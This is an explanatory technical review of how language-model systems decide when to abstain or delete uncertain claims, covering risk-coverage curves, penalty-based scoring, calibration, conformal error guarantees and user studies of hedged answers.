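A system that abstains makes fewer mistakes but also withholds some right answers, because no uncertainty score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, credit the idea of this trade-off to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, whose reject option lets a machine that sorts inputs into categories refuse the ones it is unsure about. In the modern form, selective prediction, a model produces an answer and a separate rule releases it only if a confidence score clears a threshold.

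Suppose a model would answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The system withholds the 300 answers with the highest uncertainty scores, and 195 of those are wrong. It then gives 700 answers, of which 105 are wrong. Its coverage is 70%, and its selective risk falls from 30% to 15%. But the other 105 withheld answers are right, so users get 595 right answers instead of 700.

Withholding 300 answers at random would remove about 90 wrong ones and 210 right ones, leaving the risk at 30%. A perfect score would remove only the 300 wrong answers. The AUROC in this example is 0.75 if we consider only whether the system showed or withheld each answer. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, so a real system could easily lose this many right answers.

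### Risk at every level of coverage

Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk values, and plotting all the pairs gives a risk-coverage curve. With a useful score, risk falls as the system answers fewer questions. With a perfect ranking, the model in the example would have zero risk up to 70% coverage. Beyond that, it would have to release wrong answers too, and its risk at coverage c would be 1 − 0.7/c, or about 18% at 85% coverage.

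The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. For this model it is 0.30 with a random ranking and about 0.05 with a perfect one. Even a perfect ranking can't bring it to zero, because at full coverage the system gives all 300 wrong answers.

Farquhar and colleagues plot the same curve as rejection accuracy, which is one minus the selective risk. For the model in the example, the area under this curve (AURAC) would lie between 0.70 for a random ranking and 0.95 for a perfect one. In their 2024 experiments, semantic entropy had the highest AURAC on average over the five question sets and also on the biographies.

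The AURAC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A model that gets 90% of questions right has an AURAC of 0.90 even if its uncertainty score is random, which is higher than the AURAC of a fairly good uncertainty score on the weaker model. The AURAC is therefore useful for comparing uncertainty scores on one model, but not for comparing models. Rabanser and Papernot mention that some researchers prefer the AUROC for this reason, although a higher AUROC doesn't always mean a better rejection-accuracy curve.

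An average over all cut-offs also includes many that nobody would use. On the biographies, P(True) did slightly better once more than 20% of the claims were rejected, so an operator who plans to reject a third of them should compare the two methods at that point rather than by their averages.

Better uncertainty scores can close only part of the distance to the perfect curve. Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on this distance that has five parts: some answers are unpredictable even in principle, the model has limited ability, the score ranks answers in the wrong order, the test sample is finite, and real questions differ from the training data. The third part, the ranking error, is the average chance of being right among the best possible selection of answers minus the average among those the system selects. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change which answers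 are selected at a given coverage, so it can't reduce this error.

### What a mistake should cost

The curve shows which combinations of coverage and risk are possible, but choosing among them requires a judgment about how bad a wrong answer is. One way to state it is as a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is

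p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t. A penalty of 3 points corresponds to t = 0.75, so the system should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. These are the totals for the 1,000 questions in the example:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Answer everything | Withhold 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 700 | 595 |
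| 1 | 0.50 | 400 | 490 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −200 | 280 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2,000 | −350 |

Of the 300 withheld answers, 35% were right, so withholding the whole group is better than giving it once t is above 0.35. With a penalty of 9, even the answers the system still gives do more harm than good on average, so it should withhold more of them.

The threshold applies to each answer, not to the average. The 700 released answers are 85% right overall, but the least certain among them may have only an even chance of being right. With t = 0.75, the system should withhold those as well.

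### Why tests can reward guessing

When errors carry no penalty, t is zero and any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests scored like this reward models for guessing, and that penalties for errors would change the incentive. In the first row of the table, abstention lowers the score by 105 points even though it prevents 195 mistakes, so a developer who wanted to rank highest on such a test would turn abstention off.

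Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, report an experiment that fits this argument. They trained three models with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for both errors and abstentions, and also trained versions with a penalty that depended on the requested threshold. They tested both on new questions from two datasets, using the penalised score. The versions trained with the penalty did better in all six combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B averaged +0.034 points per question when trained with the penalty, compared with −0.133 without it.

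The comparison favours the penalised training because the test used the same kind of rule. But it confirms that a model given no credit for abstaining answers too often when errors count against it.

### Turning a score into a probability

The rule needs a probability, which semantic entropy doesn't give directly. To apply a threshold of 75%, an operator first has to find out how often answers with a given entropy are right. The simplest way is to grade several hundred answers, group them by entropy and calculate the share of right answers in each group. If 60% of the answers with an entropy near 0.90 nats are right, the system should withhold such answers at t = 0.75 but release them at t = 0.50. With 100 graded answers in the group, the 60% could be off by about 10 percentage points either way. Other methods use the graded answers to set a cut-off with a guaranteed average error rate, provided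 that the new questions resemble the graded ones.

Terven and colleagues tested this step with P(True) instead of semantic entropy. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, then judged whether each answer was true. To convert the judgments into probabilities, they fitted a two-parameter curve to 500 other TriviaQA answers that they had graded. They multiplied the scoring rule above by 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The table averages coverage and score over two thresholds, 65% and 85%, and pools the answers from both to calculate risk.

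| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Risk | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| P(True), unadjusted | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained answer checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
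| Model trained to abstain, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| No answers at all | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

In the first row, the model was told the threshold and allowed to say "IDK", but it still answered most of the questions, and on TriviaQA it did worse than if it had never answered. Treating P(True) as a percentage had the same problem.

Calibration raised the TriviaQA score above zero without improving the ranking. The AUROC stayed at 0.779, but the system now stopped answering at a much better point on the same curve. At the higher threshold, it became so cautious that it released only 2 of the 2,000 answers.

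The probabilities calibrated on trivia were too high on NQ-Open. The filter released answers with an estimated chance of at least 65% of being right, but only 36% of them were right. A system calibrated on trivia and then used for other questions may therefore do worse than one that never answers.

Part of that failure comes from the grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. A person reviewed 150 responses with suggestions from ChatGPT and judged that 40 answers marked wrong were right. The responses were not a random sample, so the overall rate of grading mistakes is unknown. With the reviewed labels, the trained checker's score on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering helped or hurt.

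### When most answers have the same score

A threshold can only separate answers whose scores differ. If 40% of the questions have a semantic entropy of exactly zero, the strictest threshold that releases anything will release the answers to all of them, so coverage cannot fall between 0% and 40%. Choosing among the tied answers at random would reduce coverage without reducing risk.

Ties also limit how far declining to answer can reduce the risk. If a quarter of the unanimous answers are wrong, as Ma and colleagues found for one model on TriviaQA, no threshold on semantic entropy can bring the risk below about 25%. Someone who needs 85% of the answers to be right would have to sort the tied answers by another signal, such as token probability, or not use the system for these questions. Training that makes a model's answers more alike creates more ties.

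Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) encountered this limit in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. Their method trains five sets of adapters on top of one model and records the lowest and highest probability that any of the five versions gives to each answer. The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every other. For example, it would answer "Paris" if the five versions put Paris between 0.70 and 0.90 and Lyon between 0.05 and 0.25. If one version favoured Lyon, the ranges would overlap, and the system would present both.

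On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, this rule answered 31% to 48% of the questions, depending on the model. Manchingal and colleagues then tried to set the threshold of every other method to give the same coverage. Semantic entropy was zero on most questions even with 16 samples, so its lowest possible coverage was still too high, and they had to use that instead.

When the passages were replaced with wrong ones, the new rule answered only 4% to 8% of the questions. Semantic entropy still answered most of them, because the model's samples continued to agree. This is a hard test for a method that measures only agreement, but a plausible one, since a search tool can easily supply the wrong document.

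The same study's accuracy comparison is less informative. At 80% coverage on CoQA with Gemma 2 9B, 85% of the new method's answers were right, compared with 77.5% of those selected by semantic entropy. But the new method's answers came from fine-tuned models, while those selected by semantic entropy came from the original model, so some of the advantage may come from better answers rather than better selection.

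In this study too, the cautious rule declined many questions that the model would have answered correctly. On TriviaQA with the passage supplied, the rule answered 1% to 6% of the questions, although the model's best answer would have been right on 76% to 86% of them. One reason is that the system doesn't write out every possible answer, and it assumes that all the probability of the missing ones could belong to a single competing answer.

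Manchingal and colleagues also tried a rule with an explicit penalty for wrong answers, in which the system answers only if the lowest of five probabilities exceeds the threshold t. On CoQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 54% of the questions with 93% accuracy when the penalty was 0.5 points, and 16% with 100% accuracy when it was 4. The first setting scores higher even if each wrong answer loses 4 points. For every 100 questions, it gives about 50 right answers and 4 wrong ones, for a score of about 35, while the second setting scores 16. The lowest of the five probabilities underestimates the real chance of being right, so a system that treats it as the real chance withholds too many answers.

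### Training a model to say it doesn't know

A developer can also train the model itself to abstain as it writes, which requires no extra samples, instead of filtering its answers afterwards. Such a model is hard to compare with a filter because the two usually answer different shares of the questions. A model that answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right is not necessarily better at abstaining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might do just as well on the 5% of questions where its answers are most certain.

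Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore set the filter's threshold so that both answered the same share. They tested three ways of training a model to abstain:

- **R-Tuning** shows the model example questions that it can't answer, labelled with an admission of uncertainty.
- **TruthRL** is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error.
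- **UCPO** is also reinforcement learning, but adjusts the rewards during training to stop the model from abstaining too often.

The table shows the average risk over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Each row uses the coverage of the trained model in that row.

| Trained model | Its own risk | Semantic entropy, original model | Semantic entropy, model trained for accuracy | Probe, model trained for accuracy |
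|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

A plain filter on semantic entropy had a lower average risk than R-Tuning and UCPO, but a higher one than TruthRL. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the risk r at coverage c into parts:

r(c) = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) · D

Here r₀ is the risk without abstention, A is the net number of errors that training corrected divided by the number of answers given, and D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. In the example with 1,000 questions, r₀ is 0.30, c is 0.70, D is 0.65 and A is zero, so the risk is again 0.15. If training also corrected 35 of the remaining errors, A would be 0.05 and the risk would fall to 0.10.

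TruthRL and semantic entropy were almost equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. On average, 84.3% of the answers that TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL had a lower risk because its training also made the model answer more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the original models for accuracy alone, with no reward for abstaining, and added a filter. This lowered the average risk in most comparisons. With semantic entropy as the filter, the average risk was almost as low as TruthRL's, and with an accuracy probe it was slightly lower. The probe did better in 17 of the 27 comparisons with the three versions of TruthRL, which is not a large margin, especially as those versions behaved much alike.

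Training Llama 3.1 8B for accuracy weakened the signals that need no labelled data, including semantic entropy. This fits the earlier evidence that rewards can make agreement less informative. On TriviaQA at 74% coverage, the risk with semantic entropy rose from 7.1% to 9.7%, even though the model had become more accurate. The risk with the probe fell from 8.2% to 6.0% because the researchers trained a new probe on the changed model.

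The filter's main advantage is that an operator can move the threshold at any time. A model trained to abstain has a fixed coverage, and retraining it with a different reward hardly changes that coverage. Zhang and colleagues also trained TruthRL with rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for abstaining, where a right answer earns 1 and an error −1. To maximize its expected reward, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 75% with the first reward, and above 25% with the second. Coverage changed by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, it fell from 46% to 38% when abstaining became less attractive, although it should have risen.

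Terven and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning may contribute to this. The method compares several responses to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. If none of the responses is an abstention, raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers all their scores by 0.20 points. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the model learns nothing about the higher penalty for errors. In their experiment, asking for 85% certainty instead of 65% reduced the coverage of a model trained with both high and low thresholds by only two percentage points.

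Their results also favour filtering, although they didn't compare the methods at equal coverage. The checker in their table is a copy of the model, trained on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer is right. On TriviaQA, it released more answers than the best version trained to abstain, at a lower risk. But the checker had about four times as many training questions, and the reinforcement learning results varied a lot between runs. Both October studies used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

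Deciding whether to answer before generating a solution can still save computation. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to judge whether they could solve a problem or should pass it to a stronger system. For Qwen3-4B on maths problems, these judgments had an F1 score of 0.80, averaged over the two decisions, and took only about 150 tokens each. Semantic entropy scored 0.75 and required five full solutions per problem.

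When Yang and colleagues trained the models by imitation to output only the correct decision, the models kept on average a third of their ability to solve maths problems. With reinforcement learning, they kept all of it. A developer who measured only how well a model recognised its limits could miss such a loss of ability.

### Who goes without an answer

Refusals affect some users more than others. PopQA contains many questions about little-known people, places and works, while most TriviaQA questions are about better-known facts. The table shows the results on both sets for the models that Zhang and colleagues trained with the standard version of TruthRL.

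| Model | Declined, TriviaQA | Declined, PopQA | Risk, TriviaQA | Risk, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 80% | 16% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 80% | 15% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 57% | 11% | 28% |

People who ask about rare topics get far fewer answers than people who ask about common ones, and the answers they do get are wrong about two or three times as often. Most of these refusals are probably justified, since the models know less about rare topics. But the users who most need help may be those who have few other places to find an answer.

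An overall figure can hide this. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are in English and 100 are in Bengali, and the system declines 20% of the English questions and 60% of the Bengali ones. Overall coverage is 76%, close to the 80% for English questions.

In languages with less training data, the system may also withhold answers that the model knows. If the entailment judge was trained on little Bengali, it may treat equivalent answers as different, which raises the entropy. Dentan and colleagues blamed entailment classifiers for poorer error detection even in French, German and Spanish. With a single threshold for all languages, Bengali speakers would lose more right answers for each error avoided.

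Converting entropy to probability separately for each language would correct for this, but it requires graded answers in every language, and the languages with the worst problem have the fewest. An operator can also send the questions the system declines to a stronger model or a person, as in the system of Yang and colleagues. The user then gets an answer, and the operator pays for the extra work.

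## Can the error rate be guaranteed, and what is removed to achieve it?

Conformal prediction lets an operator set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate on average, as long as new questions resemble the ones used to set it. It works with any uncertainty score, even a random one. A poor score only makes the system withhold or delete more to meet the chosen rate, so the practical question is how much it has to remove.

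### Setting the threshold from graded examples

Suppose an operator grades a model's answers to 19 questions and counts how many of ten further samples agree with each answer. Fourteen answers are right, and the five wrong ones have 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9 agreeing samples. The system will release an answer only if more than t samples agree with it, so for each question the program records the lowest t that keeps a wrong answer from being released. This is 0 if the answer is right and the number of agreeing samples if it is wrong.

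To keep the chance of an error at or below α, the program sorts the n recorded values from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th value is 7. The system should release an answer only if at least eight of the ten samples agree with it.

The proof assumes that the graded questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new question's value is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It is above the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. Ties can only make an error less likely. The proof does not depend on how the model works or how good the score is.

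The number of graded examples limits how low an error rate (α) an operator can guarantee. With 19 examples, the lowest possible α is 1/20, or 5%. Guaranteeing 1% takes at least 99 examples.

### Withholding whole answers

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) apply this rule to agreement between samples. Gemini Pro gives one answer at temperature zero and ten more at temperature 0.9, then judges how many of the ten match the first. A version that needs less compute uses a single prompt to get the number of matches and averages the possible numbers, weighted by their token probabilities. This gives fractional scores such as 7.4, so fewer questions are tied at the threshold.

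The count of matches is closer to semantic confidence than to semantic entropy. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prefer the count because entropy describes all the samples together, while the system has to decide about one answer.

They report that the method reliably kept errors within the chosen limit. To do this, it withheld about as many answers on TriviaQA as a threshold on the answer's probability did, but far fewer on Temporal Sequences, a dataset with many longer answers.

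The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers 20% of the questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 10% limit, although its selective risk is 50%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues chose this definition because a stricter threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers. A stricter threshold can, however, increase selective risk. If one of ten answers is wrong and the system withholds one of the right ones, the risk rises from 10% to 11%.

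The guarantee also holds only on average over all the sets of graded examples the operator might have drawn. One unlucky set can give a threshold that is too lenient for as long as the system uses it. To be 95% sure of staying within the limit, an operator can add a safety margin. The simplest one that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with δ = 0.05, is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples. A 10% limit then allows only 61 wrong answers among the 1,000 graded questions, compared with 99 for the average guarantee. With 100 examples the margin is over 12 points, so this formula cannot be used for a 10% limit, though the researchers also tested tighter ones.

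Consistent errors do not invalidate the guarantee, because the graded examples contain them too, but they can greatly increase the number of questions the system must decline. If all ten samples agree on a wrong answer to 15% of the questions, a system that relies on agreement can guarantee a 10% limit on errors only by declining nearly every question.

The guarantee also depends on how the operator grades the examples. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers from each dataset by hand. On TriviaQA, a grader that counts how many of the reference's words appear in the answer made no mistakes. On Temporal Sequences, it made 13, so they used a language model to grade those answers. They set its cut-off so that it misjudged only four of the 100 answers, and calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one.

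### Deleting claims until the rest is right

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete an answer's least certain claims and keep the rest. This is less drastic than declining to answer when, for example, only one sentence in a biography is doubtful.

A text counts as correct here if a reference, such as everything one can find on Google, entails it. The text need not entail the reference, so a text that gives only the year is correct even if the reference gives the full date. Deleting claims makes a text less specific and so easier for the reference to entail. An empty text makes no claims and is always correct, so deleting enough claims will meet any target error rate.

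GPT-4 writes the answer, splits it into claims and writes five more answers to the same request. A claim's score depends on how many of those five answers support it, and GPT-4's stated confidence breaks ties. The program deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and GPT-4 turns the rest back into prose.

The quantile rule sets the threshold as before, but each graded text now contributes the score of its best-supported false claim. Suppose there are nine graded biographies and no tie-breaker. One biography has no false claims, and in the other eight, the best-supported false claim appears in 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of the extra answers. To promise that 80% of new biographies will be free of false claims, the program uses the eighth of the nine values, which is 4, and keeps only claims that appear in all five extra answers. For a promise of 60%, it uses the sixth value, which is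 2, and keeps claims that appear in at least three. If a few graded texts each contain even one well-supported false claim, the program may therefore delete many true claims from all later texts.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 requests from each of three datasets and labelled the claims by hand. The figures are approximate:

| Dataset | Texts with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
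|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Google searches (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 75% | 90% | 10% |

When the threshold was repeatedly set on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, the average share of correct texts was close to the target. The share varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, much of which is expected with only 25 texts in each half.

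The biographies improved the most but also lost the most claims. Most lost about half, so the system was not just refusing the hard requests. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee, that at least 70% of the remaining claims in a biography would be correct, but this saved only a few more claims.

### Keeping more of the text

The method deleted much more at a stricter target and with an older model. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied it to GPT-3.5's answers to several thousand medical questions. With a 90% guarantee and the same kind of support score, the filtered answers kept 24% of their claims on average.

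The first of their two improvements was a better score, which combines four signals: support among samples, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the text, and the token probability when the model judges the claim. Their program adjusts the weights of these signals to keep as many claims as possible while meeting the guarantee. This raised the average share of claims kept to 39%.

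The promised probability can also vary between questions. The program aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and estimates what probability it can then promise, instead of deleting claims until every answer reaches 90%. The resulting probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it.

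An answer with a promised 63% probability of having no unsupported claims still has a 37% chance of containing at least one, which is high for medical advice. But the percentage is useful if it is accurate, and in the tests it was. For example, of the answers with a promised probability between 70% and 75%, about that share had no unsupported claims. The method now works more like a warning than a filter, because the reader gets most of the text along with an estimate of how far to trust it.

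"Unsupported" is a weaker finding than "false" because GPT-3.5 judged each claim against a reference answer, and a language model had written many of the references. A true claim that the reference leaves out would count as unsupported and make the filter stricter than necessary. A mistake in the reference could let a false claim count as supported and make the filter too lenient.

### A promise about the average question

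A 90% guarantee covers the filtered answers as a group, so the chance that a particular answer is correct can be much lower. Suppose that out of 1,000 filtered biographies, 900 are about well-known people and 5% of those contain an error, while 100 are about obscure people and 55% of those do. In total, 100 biographies contain an error, which meets the guarantee, but a user who asks about an obscure person will get a faulty biography more often than not.

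Cherian and colleagues found that, across 8,516 biographies, the error rate under a single threshold varied with how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Support among samples predicted errors less well on biographies than on medical questions, so they allowed up to three false claims per biography to avoid deleting too much.

Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee the error rate for every possible question only by withholding so much that the guarantee is worthless. Cherian and colleagues instead guarantee it for groups the operator chooses in advance, such as medical fields or levels of popularity. They replace the single quantile with a quantile regression, which finds the threshold that minimises a penalty. For a 90% target, the penalty for a threshold one unit too low is nine times the penalty for one that is one unit too high, so the best single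 threshold is the 90th percentile. If the threshold can differ between groups, each group gets its own 90th percentile.

With this method, the error rate stayed at the target regardless of how well known the subject was. The system kept fewer claims about obscure people than about well-known ones, so people with unusual questions get shorter answers rather than less reliable ones.

### What separate guarantees cost

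Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured how many questions go unanswered when the error rate is limited. Their main test used 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, with the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score instead of resampling. They wanted to be 95% sure that the selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, was at most 10%.

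The questions were divided into easy, medium and hard groups. The program first tries the threshold for the question's own group, then a general threshold set on the questions that the group thresholds leave unanswered. Because several guarantees have to hold at once, the 5% allowance for failure is divided among them. With five groups in the calculation, each gets 1%.

| Model | Risk without abstention | One threshold: coverage | Risk | Group thresholds: coverage | Risk |
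|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.3% | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

For every 1,000 questions to Qwen, the group thresholds prevent about 50 wrong answers and withhold about 320 right ones. They also reduce the risk far below the 10% the operator was willing to accept. Dividing the allowance causes about 11 of the 37 percentage points of lost coverage, and using separate thresholds causes the rest.

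Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level helps when the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues set the thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a set in which half the questions were hard. With a single threshold, Qwen exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials and Llama in 32%, but neither model exceeded it in any trial with separate thresholds. The breaches were mostly small, since Qwen's average risk with a single threshold was 9.9%.

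Much of this protection comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues made the single threshold strict enough to match their method's coverage, it protected the groups about equally well. This may be because they counted a question as hard if the model was uncertain about it, using the same uncertainty score as the thresholds, so refusing hard questions is almost the same as applying one strict threshold. Groups based on language or topic could give a different result. An operator using a single threshold would also need to work out how strict to make it, which the group method does automatically.

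Even when the questions did not change, one threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method should allow this in only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of graded examples, but the formula already accounts for sample size. A more likely cause is that the program tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes, without correcting for the number of attempts. The test samples were also small, so some breaches may be due to chance.

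Guarantees are also harder to obtain for small groups. To be 95% sure that a group's risk is below 10%, an operator needs at least 29 graded answers from it, all correct. A benchmark with 57 subjects and three difficulty levels has 171 groups, and many will be too small for their own guarantee.

### When the questions or the prompt change

The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the graded ones, and the method does not detect when this stops being true. Terven and colleagues saw a related failure when they calibrated on trivia and tested on Google searches. In a test by Salem and colleagues, changing the wording of the prompt was enough to break the guarantee. They set a threshold for Qwen with an ordinary prompt, then told the model to reason step by step, and the risk rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold brought the risk down to 6.7%, but coverage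 fell from 67% to 36%.

Moving a threshold to another dataset can also make it too strict. Llama answered only 29% of the science questions with a threshold set on a harder test, but 70% with one set on 500 graded science questions. When the only graded questions were 25 science questions, the program could not certify any threshold, so the system answered nothing.

Random grading mistakes have a similar effect. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of the grades used to set Qwen's threshold, coverage fell from 85% to 57%. When they reversed 10%, it fell to 9%. Most of the answers were right, so most of the reversals turned right answers into apparent errors. A grader that tends to accept wrong answers would instead make the threshold too lenient. This is more dangerous because the system would still appear to meet its target.

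### Whether the shortened text still makes sense

Mohri and Hashimoto give examples of what remains after their method deletes claims. It removed the date of birth and supposed award nominations from GPT-4's biography of the journalist Michael Valpy but kept the description of his career. It removed everything from the biography of the Colombian athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the user got a suggestion to try a search engine.

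Some of the other texts are correct but misleading. GPT-4's original answer about John Estes listed four people with that name and included a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, so a user looking for someone else would have no sign that others share the name. In the biography of the high jumper Sharad Kumar, the filter removed the fact that he had polio but kept the statement that he pursued sport "despite his condition".

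Omissions can do more harm in advice. Suppose an answer gives the usual dose of a drug and then a lower dose for people with kidney disease. If few of the other samples mention the exception, the filter may delete it and keep the usual dose. The text still meets the guarantee because every remaining claim is true, but a reader with kidney disease could take too much.

In a chain of reasoning, later steps depend on earlier ones. One maths problem asked for the sum i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 got the middle term wrong, so the filter removed that step and the final result, which depended on it. The user was left with i + i⁻²⁵ + i and still had to work out the middle term. This is better than a wrong answer, but it helps only a user who can finish the calculation.

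The guarantee covers the list of surviving claims, which GPT-4 then turns into prose. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that GPT-4 adds and removes nothing in this step. They suggest showing the claims next to the text so that the user can check.

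## Do people judge answers better when they see the signal?

Unlike a filter that withholds answers or deletes claims, a warning leaves readers to decide whether to trust an answer, so it helps only if they reject more wrong answers without also rejecting many right ones. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance.

In most of the experiments below, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see signs of doubt or disagreement. But none of the experiments showed people a real semantic entropy score and then measured how many questions they got right.

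### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI. The other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. The second saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", in half the replies, and the third saw an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...", in half. The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so a hedge was no evidence that a reply was wrong.

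People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% of those who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over no hedges. People without AI did best, at 74.2%. They reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw replies without hedges, so doing your own search is better than relying on a system that is wrong half the time.

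An exploratory analysis split the results by whether the system was right and whether it hedged. The table shows the share of questions people got right:

| Group | System right, no hedge | System right, hedge | System wrong, no hedge | System wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | – | 33.0% | – |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
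| No AI | 77.9% | – | 64.7% | – |

Both kinds of hedge helped more on wrong replies than they hurt on right ones. The impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the reply it appeared in. The first-person hedge also seems to have made people warier of wrong replies that had no hedge, which may be why it did better overall. The drawback for the developer is that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 without hedges).

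Hedges based on a real uncertainty score would be better placed than random ones. Suppose half the replies were right, every wrong reply had a first-person hedge and no right reply did. If people reacted as they do in the table, they would get (92.2 + 52.0)/2 = 72% right, about the same as without AI. If 80% of the replies were right, they would get 84%, compared with 77% without hedges and 75% without AI. People might also react more strongly once they learned that the hedges were informative, which they could not learn from eight questions with random hedges.

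Doubt is unusually useful for yes-or-no questions because anyone who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one, whereas someone who rejects a wrong name or date still has to find the correct one.

### How people read different phrases

The wording of a hedge matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by each of a long list of phrases:

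| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

People almost never relied on an answer introduced with "not 100% sure", though someone who is 95% sure could truthfully say that. "Pretty sure" and "pretty certain" mean nearly the same thing, yet the rates at which people relied on answers introduced with them differ by 28 percentage points. Some of this may be noise, since every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase.

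A developer who wants to express an uncertainty score in words would therefore have to test the phrases on users. None of the listed phrases falls between 16% and 52%, where a developer would want one for an answer that is more likely wrong than right but still worth knowing.

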